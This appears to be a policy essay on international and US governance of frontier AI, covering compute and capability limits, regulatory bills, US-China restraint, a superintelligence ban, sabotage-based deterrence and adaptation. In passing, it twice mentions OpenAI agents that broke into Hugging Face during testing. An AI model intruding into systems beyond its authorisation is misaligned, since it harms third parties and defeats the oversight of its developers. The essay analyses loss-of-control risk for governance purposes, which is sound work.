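On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that companies should keep building smarter AI but people must keep control. A short commentary of the same title by Downes (2026) quotes the two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

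OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If *L* is the model's average loss per word, then

perplexity = *e*^*L*.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicts the next word about as well as if it had narrowed the choice to four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the main stage of training, but before the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

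One big advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP limit is that better algorithms weaken only the FLOP limit, because they also lower perplexity. An employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some of the evidence:

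| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would have given developers a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Developers could also shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Laws have the same weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules in several countries assume developers make AI more capable by scaling up pretraining, while companies were turning to other methods.

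According to oaoage, Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That seems sensible, but companies could find it much harder to agree on three numbers than on one.

Few companies can train a frontier model, and all of them would need to comply with OpenAI's proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab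 should keep scaling at maximum speed*). But until somebody enforces them, one company that passed the limit could persuade all the others to stop waiting.

Companies behind the frontier could undermine a limit even if the leaders kept to it. If the leading American companies stopped at a limit and Moonshot didn't, Moonshot could overtake them within months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Z.ai had delays after American companies made distillation harder, which supports this. The American companies could therefore stay at the limit for longer than their current lead suggests before being overtaken, but nobody knows how much longer.

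### Three US bills

A government can force companies to comply, at least at home. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed a more regular process. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

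Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

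Requiring approval before release is well timed, because the developer still holds the only copies of the weights. But the requirement covers only companies that American law can reach, so Moonshot could still publish a model for Americans to download. The requirement also doesn't cover models that companies test or use internally, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the company might catch that sort of incident.

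Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, recommends that any decision to block or release a model be temporary and reversible where possible. Approval of an open-weight model can't be temporary, so a regulator would have to be much surer before granting it.

There is already some evidence of how much evaluators inside a company can see and disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier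 labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Government evaluators could have stronger legal rights than METR did, but they would face the same conflict between openness and secrecy. China's government would have little reason to believe an American official who vouched for an American company, especially if the official couldn't show the evidence.

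The SAFE AI Act's timetable is also a problem. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, more than twice the longest time open-weight models have recently taken to match hosted models' cyber skills.

### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

A national law can't give the United States or China confidence in the other. The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that independent auditors can check.

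Whether restraint is rational depends on how a country values the possible outcomes. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both countries at 2, and holding back alone at 1. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner might lose control of what it built. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than one half, and audits help by raising *p*.

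If the country instead values racing alone at 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so mutual trust isn't enough. The agreement would need a good chance of exposing cheats, as in Gan's model, where a successful breakout is worth more than cooperation. The argument for restraint is therefore much stronger if leaders believe winning the race would be dangerous for them too.

The same example shows why having few participants helps. Suppose each of the other parties has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the rest, and a single cheat ruins the agreement. With one other party, *p* is 90%. With six it is 53%, and with seven it is 48%, which is too low. An agreement that makes sense for seven parties therefore no longer makes sense for eight, even though each party is just as trustworthy.

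Martin and Kelly's model depends on two governments and the few companies they regulate. If either government cheats, the other loses its reason to hold back, so the agreement could end suddenly. If a capable developer appears in a third country, the two governments may have to bring it into the agreement.

### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) and proposes that countries prohibit the development of AI vastly more capable than humans. Miotti thinks no country has an interest in building such a system, or in anyone else building one, because nobody knows how to keep control of it.

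The proposal depends on the industry behind AI. Miotti points to ASML, TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia, and to data centres that use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one such centre in the United Arab Emirates. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would respond by imposing sanctions or export controls, or by sharing intelligence.

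An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. This is easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence because inspectors can check it with the methods they would use for other compute limits. They can't measure superintelligence directly, so a ban on it also needs a measurable warning sign. Compute is the obvious one, but nobody knows how much superintelligence will take.

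If a single country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the ban would fail even if every other country complied. Miotti also concedes that within a few years the resources needed to build one could become too small to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually be able to do it. The ban would weaken gradually as detection got harder, but it could then fail suddenly.

Miotti is encouraged by nuclear non-proliferation, which also looked unlikely at first. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly stopped countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A ban on superintelligence would require major powers to do that. Miotti's best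 reply is that a weapon is of little use to a country that can't control it.

### How the proposals compare

The table also covers mechanisms from earlier in the debate, including the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It adds deterrence by sabotage, in which countries threaten to attack a rival's data centres or their power supply. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines this approach. Adaptation isn't in the table because it doesn't control access to anything scarce.

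| Proposal | Scarce thing | Who must comply | What one defector can undo | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Fissile material | States with nuclear material | Its own promise | Gradually |
| OpenAI's limits | Ability to train frontier models | All frontier developers | The others' willingness to wait | Suddenly |
| FRONTIER Act | Unreleased frontier models | Developers under US law | The block on that ability, by publishing weights abroad | Suddenly |
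| MONITOR Act | Unreleased frontier models | Developers under US law | The need for approval, by publishing weights abroad | Suddenly |
| SAFE AI Act | Access to frontier developers | Developers under US law | Oversight of its own work | Gradually |
| Martin and Kelly's model | Frontier developers open to audit | United States and China | The other's reason for restraint | Suddenly |
| Ban on superintelligence | Chips and large data centres | Every state able to build it | Everything, if it loses control | Gradually, then suddenly |
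| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Weights | Developer and its hosts | The whole withdrawal, by leaking | Suddenly |
| Limits on publishing weights | Weights | Developers near the frontier | The limit on that ability | Suddenly |
| Chip export controls | New chips | Chip makers and their governments | Limits on the chips it diverts | Gradually |
| Data-centre inspection | Large sites | States with such sites | Checks on its hidden sites | Gradually |
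| Whole-Lab Inspection | Frontier developers | United States and China | Checks on its secret projects | Gradually |
| MIRI's halt | Chips and research knowledge | Nearly every state with AI chips | The halt, if it builds superintelligence | Gradually, then suddenly |
| Plan A | Declared chips | United States and China at first | The balance between them | Gradually, unless one leaves |
| Chip licences | Chips with an off switch | Chip makers and key holders | Limits on chips it makes itself | Gradually |
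| Deterrence by sabotage | Large data centres and power supply | Nobody has to agree | The threat against its hidden sites | Gradually |

Proposals that rely on controlling files or on promises tend to fail suddenly, while those that control hardware usually weaken over years. This is a good reason to prefer hardware controls, but they are slower to set up and don't help with models that are already public.

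### Few developers, chip makers, data centres or holders of weights?

When people say that AI governance depends on "a few actors", they could mean any of four groups, and each could stop being small at a different time.

The number of people who hold a model's weights can change the fastest. A model held by one company may be available for millions of people to download a day later, so any control that relies on keeping the weights secret has to achieve its purpose quickly.

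The need for large data centres declines more gradually. Suppose a capability takes 100,000 H100 chips three months to train today. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, 10,000 chips could do it in the same time after a little over two years. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site that size is about the smallest satellites can reliably find. Training the most advanced models may still require enormous data centres, so satellites could keep finding the leading developers' sites even when they can no longer reliably find those of developers reproducing earlier capabilities.

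The number of frontier developers may also stay small for a long time, because the biggest budgets keep growing. But rules that apply only to those developers would cover a shrinking share of the world's dangerous models.

Chip makers will probably stay a small group the longest, since a rival to ASML or TSMC would need years and a great deal of money. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most agreements would be a farce without the United States, which builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply chain. But if China learned to make enough advanced chips of its own, Washington could restrict China's supply only with Beijing's agreement, even though there would still be very few chip makers.

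An agreement can allow for these differences by giving each control point its own institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes national regulators for developers, an international agency that would begin with model tests and later try out data-centre inspections, and a separate agreement on chips. The chip agreement could continue even if developers became too numerous to supervise, whereas a single treaty that relied on every control point might collapse when the first one failed.

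### The danger of concentrated power

Control is easiest when few actors have the technology, but those actors then have power over everyone else, which may be the best objection to the whole approach. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which lasted 18 days by Rasser's count, showed how one government could cut off users around the world who had no vote in its elections. A regulator that approves models could favour companies that please the president. Established companies might welcome strict rules because the rules keep out competitors. A country that persuaded everyone else to stop developing AI could secretly continue and gain more power than any state has ever had.

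OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that a future with broadly distributed power is safer, and the company's November statement says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is in tension with limits that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, would set together.

The usual reply is that wide distribution can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* opposes control of the economy by any company or oligopoly, but also rejects a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people. If one person can make a pathogen that kills a million others, spreading that ability to more people doesn't balance power, because having one pathogen doesn't protect anyone from another.

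Publishing a model's weights may also distribute power less than people hope. If everybody could download a model and each copy needed eight chips, a company with a million chips could run 125,000 copies, while a university with 80 chips could run ten. Having the weights would protect the university from losing access, which is valuable, but the company could still do far more with the model.

The objection also applies to some proposals much more than others. A ban on superintelligence gives some power to whoever enforces it, but it doesn't give anyone a superintelligence. A licensing system gives a few approved companies abilities that others aren't allowed to have. The extreme case is an international monopoly, in which only one shared project may build the most advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that this would need less invasive monitoring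 than a system of inspections, but might erode national sovereignty. A monopoly would also make control of the project extremely valuable.

One compromise is to concentrate as little control as possible. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposes letting AI of roughly 2025 capability spread widely with few new rules, and treating superintelligence separately. Governments could also put time limits on any decision to block a model and allow appeals to a court. But this needs a clear line between ordinary and dangerous AI. Setting the line too high will let dangerous models spread, and setting it too low will let a few officials decide what everybody else may use.

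## Would enough countries join, and what could be done about those that do not?

The United States and China could probably slow frontier AI by themselves for a few years, but so far they have agreed only to talk. Many more countries would have to join to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability, because a country with 10,000 chips can already repeat the training of a model that was impressive two years ago.

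### What have the United States and China agreed?

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two presidents wanted a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington issued no matching statement at the time. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, though it appears to leave out AI and advanced chips, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

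In September Xi made a state visit to Washington, and this time both governments published written accounts of what they had agreed on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), lists the same two items in almost the same words but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said China had agreed to use that term too, but it doesn't appear in Xinhua's list.

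Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls the result a "pact", which is too strong because each government published its own list, and the passages on AI contain no limits on models, no inspections and no penalties. The Chinese list mentions a planned memorandum, but it is between the two militaries and concerns crisis communication. Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

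The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account doesn't mention the AI dialogue due that month.

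Other accounts described a more substantial result. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety. Neither agreement appears in Xinhua's account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents may well have meant it, but without that explanation inspectors would have nothing to check.

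### Who would do the negotiating?

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran them, without anyone who could test a frontier model or had authority over one.

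Asia Society thinks both governments still have an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, most of the expertise is at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Five large developers let CAISI test their models, but testing is voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because of past work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its test results.

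The agencies with more power know less about testing models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office mostly deal with intelligence and network security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a leading role because the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, but his department has few staff for this work and little experience with AI.

An executive order of June 2026 began to connect the two groups. Security agencies will work with CAISI on a test of models' hacking abilities, and developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. But developers' participation is voluntary, and the test is classified. American negotiators would find it hard to agree with China on a danger threshold if they couldn't say where their own was.

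China has a similar problem. Asia Society lists eight ministries, agencies and armed forces with a stake in AI, but none is clearly responsible for judging the dangers of frontier models. If American testers warned that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, it isn't obvious which Chinese agency could both check the result and order the developer to act.

Asia Society expects talks between the United States and China to take at least one to two years and lead to several narrow arrangements instead of one treaty. Biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subjects, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain those abilities. The US Department of Energy has some experience to offer, because it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. Hacking is more sensitive because the United States accuses China of attacking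 its infrastructure and copying its models.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and produced reports on shared terminology. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on these talks. Sun doubts that the Chinese and U.S. militaries will soon be open about nuclear weapons, and would start with less sensitive subjects, such as how to assess the risks of losing control of advanced AI.

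Xiao warns that governments may struggle to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. The Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether OpenAI had lost control of a test or the US government had ordered an attack. The incident channel could help in such a case even if the two countries never agreed on any limits.

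### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

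Some people think inspections would be close to useless, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, while the United States develops AI as fast as it can.

An American company that broke an agreement would risk lawsuits and leaks to the press, while a Chinese company with its government's support would risk much less. But the history of arms control suggests that inspections make a big difference. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014, 13 years after those inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty.

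Denying China technology has some of the same weaknesses as an agreement. Both require knowing where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite smuggling and Chinese customers' use of foreign cloud services. They estimate that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. At five years, only a quarter of that control would remain after ten, so denial would also only buy time. The estimate deserves some caution because the article says Claude largely wrote the part it comes from.

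Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint is stronger if both countries fear losing control of AI, but the amount of fear required depends on who is ahead. As an illustration, suppose winning a race is worth 100 to a country, losing it 10, an agreement that both sides keep 50, and a race in which somebody loses control of AI nothing at all. Let *w* be the country's chance of winning and *q* the chance that a race ends in loss of control. Racing is then worth

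(1 − *q*)(100*w* + 10(1 − *w*)).

The agreement is better once *q* is high enough. In the last column of the table, the rival has a 20% chance of cheating successfully. That would leave the country with 10, so the agreement's average value falls to 42.

| Country's chance of winning a race | Risk of losing control that justifies an agreement | The same, if the rival may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | Any |
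| 50% | Above 9% | Above 24% |
| 90% | Above 45% | Above 54% |

A country that expects to lose the AI race wants an agreement even if it sees no danger in AI. China's support for international rules is therefore equally weak evidence that it plans to cheat and that it fears AI. The leading country has to fear AI before it will want an agreement. But the American lead is now short enough that an agreement may look more attractive to Washington than it did in 2024.

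### How many members are enough?

The number of members an agreement needs depends on what it is trying to control.

| Aim | Who has to join |
|---|---|
| Slow frontier training | United States and China at first, then anyone who catches up |
| Control the supply of new chips | Also Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Keep a fixed ability from spreading further | Every country with enough chips and skilled developers |
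| Stop the use of models already public | Practically every country, and some copies would still escape |

The two largest AI powers could start without waiting for other countries. If Scher and colleagues are right about how soon a third country could catch up, the two powers would have a couple of years to recruit more members.

Controlling new chips requires the cooperation of the places that make chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan is one of these places, but Beijing regards it as part of China and wouldn't accept it signing as a state. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could do something similar.

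A treaty can also set the minimum membership it needs to take effect. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. The treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force because a few of those countries haven't ratified it. An AI agreement would do better to follow the Montreal Protocol and take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's AI chips.

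But even if members held 95% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips, non-members would have about a million. Those chips could supply 24 million chip-hours a day, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run more than eight times. A country with 10,000 chips could do one such run in about 12 days. Members would therefore need to monitor the largest cluster available to any non-member, as well as the total number of chips outside the agreement.

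Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review recent proposals and recommend a treaty that would require strict oversight only above a compute threshold. Most countries would give up almost nothing by joining, since nobody there trains models that large. Their membership would be useful later, when the threshold had to fall and started to affect their own developers, but that is also when they would be most tempted to leave.

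### Countries that rely on open-weight models

An agreement between the United States and China to stop publishing advanced models would look very different to the governments of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. Asia Society suggests that the American order against Fable 5 pushed foreign companies and leaders to consider Chinese open-weight models. A government that had switched to those models would then see the two powers agree to stop supplying them. Sun says that cooperation between China and the United States shouldn't create a "G2", and that sharing open-source technology could help poorer countries catch up. Both aims would be hard to meet while limiting what developers everywhere may publish.

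Still, many of these countries want a dependable model more than they want the best one. Older open-weight models can translate documents and help run public services, and nobody can take them away. An agreement that allowed new open-weight models below a certain capability level would meet much of this need. It wouldn't satisfy a country that wanted cyber defences as good as an attacker's tools.

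For stronger models, members could promise access that no single government can withdraw. They could also install a model in a country's own data centre, although every additional site with the weights makes a leak more likely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept that promise. Countries asked to give up advanced open-weight models would therefore have good reason to demand real limits on American and Chinese models too.

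China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and an essay in Völkerrechtsblog argues that it should be a treaty body that monitors compliance and helps members get technology. That help would give poorer countries something in return for joining. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposal as a way for Beijing to write the rules and speed up the flow of technology to itself.

### Chips, sanctions and shared benefits

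Members could refuse to sell chips to a country that stayed out. This is the most direct way to limit its AI development, but the country would keep the chips and models it already had. If China could export advanced chips, it would also have to support the ban for it to work.

The United States has changed its chip policy so often that access to chips has become a less convincing reward. By May 2026 it had eased controls on some AI chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November, around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. If a government expects its chip supply to depend on the next summit, it has good reason to build its own chips.

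The Montreal Protocol penalized non-members by barring members from trading the banned ozone-depleting chemicals with them, and it rewarded poorer members with a fund that helped them pay for alternatives. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Industry's ability to make substitutes for those chemicals helped a great deal, but a country that wants the most capable AI may not accept a substitute.

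Penalties and rewards are also better at getting countries to join than at stopping members from cheating. Suppose a country would gain 10 from a forbidden project, gain 4 from membership, and lose 20 under sanctions. If it openly stays out, it gains 10 and loses 24, so it should join. But if it joins and runs the project in secret, it loses the 24 only if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 10/24, or about 42%. If a small project has only a 5% chance of discovery, the combined loss from sanctions and forfeited benefits would have to exceed 200 to deter it.

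Some benefits offered to members could spread the capabilities that an agreement is meant to restrict. Dodge and Hochberg point to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology. The technology and the people trained to use it sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Members of an AI agreement could reduce this danger by sharing access to hosted models, or fixes for software flaws, instead of model weights. They could then withdraw the access from a country that cheated. However, supporters of open-weight models want to avoid relying on benefits that other countries can withdraw.

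### Could the threat of sabotage restrain a country that won't join?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of restraint called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which doesn't require any country to sign an agreement. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return.

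If one country comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. That country may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and the result could be a disaster for everyone if it doesn't. Rivals don't need equally advanced AI to stop the project, because sabotaging a training run is much easier than completing one.

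A rival could begin by spying on the project, then covertly hack it to spoil its training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. A government that expects this response has little to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers are already more or less in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of the work inside to prevent mistakes.

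The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to work before the rival finishes its project. The saboteur must notice the project in time, find its computers and do enough damage.

An AI project is difficult to sabotage if it is small or scattered. If a saboteur has a 90% chance of finding and disabling each site, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all of a project's working copies at ten sites is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Scattering doesn't always help, since a training run that needs all ten sites at once would stop when any of them failed. But developers can design a run to tolerate such losses, as the *Agora* project did.

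Hendrycks and colleagues answer that satellites aren't the only way to find a project. A serious attempt at superintelligence would need many employees as well as a great deal of computing power, and a rival can recruit those employees or hack their messages. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't rely on sabotage to stop terrorists and other small groups. They instead propose nonproliferation, which means tracking AI chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models.

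The first answer is convincing for now, while the leading projects employ thousands of people. It will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because projects will have fewer employees for spies to recruit. The second answer works only for abilities that haven't spread yet.

Sabotage could also lead countries to hide their AI programmes, which would make them harder to sabotage. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a secret uranium programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A country that feared an attack on its data centres might likewise move its work to smaller, hidden sites.

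Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might mistake a faulty cable for sabotage. Such a mistake would be very dangerous between countries with nuclear weapons, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want more openness. But two governments that could agree on what would trigger sabotage, and let each other inspect their data centres, would already have much of what a formal agreement needs. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful for persuading governments to accept inspections than for replacing inspections.

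### Legal routes that need no new treaty

A new treaty could take years, and the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Koh, who was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, and Walton argue that warnings from AI companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts. Some of this work can begin with existing law.

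International law already forbids states from using AI agents to interfere coercively in other countries' affairs, as an analysis in Just Security explains. It also arguably requires a state to try to prevent agents that people develop or use on its territory from harming people and companies abroad. This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, would apply even to countries that never join an AI agreement.

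Due diligence would be most useful once a government knows about a particular danger. If attacks on Canadian hospitals were coming from a data centre in Virginia, Canada could tell Washington and demand that it take reasonable steps to stop them. If Washington did nothing, Canada could respond with countermeasures. These are proportionate steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending an obligation under a trade agreement, but they exclude the use of force, such as bombing the data centre.

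The duty is much less clear for open-weight models. A government could argue that it took reasonable care when it let a company publish a model, and that a stranger caused the harm by removing the safeguards two years later. Koh and Walton's call for urgency makes most sense here, because states could agree now on what reasonable care requires before a developer publishes weights, such as independent tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

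The UN Security Council could go further and impose a duty on every country at once. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to license large AI data centres or to control the weights of the most dangerous models. Countries with weak governments would need help to enforce it, as they have needed with Resolution 1540. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto the resolution.

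## What can be done about a capability that can no longer be contained?

Once a dangerous capability is public, governments can still reduce the harm it does by making attacks harder to carry out, blocking more of them and helping victims recover. Supporters of this approach, called adaptation or sometimes resilience, want the work to start before a capability spreads. Cybersecurity is its first big test, because some defenders got a powerful model months before similar ones were likely to become public. So far they have found software flaws much faster than anyone can repair them.

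### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Limits on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that those steps will happen and acting on the other three.

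Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret designs. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by filtering email and letting only a few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers make the stolen files less useful to a buyer. These measures work whichever model wrote the emails.

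Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger threats. They offer the measures as illustrations and don't judge how well each would work.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media in an election | Make interference a crime | Label or remove fakes | Investigate openly, and rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Terrorists hacking infrastructure | Agree to prosecute attackers across borders | Use AI to find and repair flaws | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |
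| Too much reliance on AI decisions | Restrict automation where the stakes are high | Require human approval and audits | Remove the AI system from its role |

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack a power grid or make a pathogen. But in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to keep such abilities scarce forever would be invasive and ineffective. She would treat the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when everybody can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

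Delaying an open release or detecting a capability earlier lengthens the buffer. If a capability appears in a hosted model in January and in an open-weight model in July, defenders have six months to prepare. They would have nine if the open release were delayed until October, or if tests on earlier models had shown the previous October that the capability was coming. Toner therefore supports short delays, and thinks many people who call for nonproliferation privately want little more than a delay of a year or two.

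Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. It may well be over, since today's open-weight models are far ahead of the best models of early 2025. Filtering dangerous material out of training data could extend the buffer, but only if every developer did so. In a later podcast interview (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution), she presented the same idea as time that society needs to build resilience.

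### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

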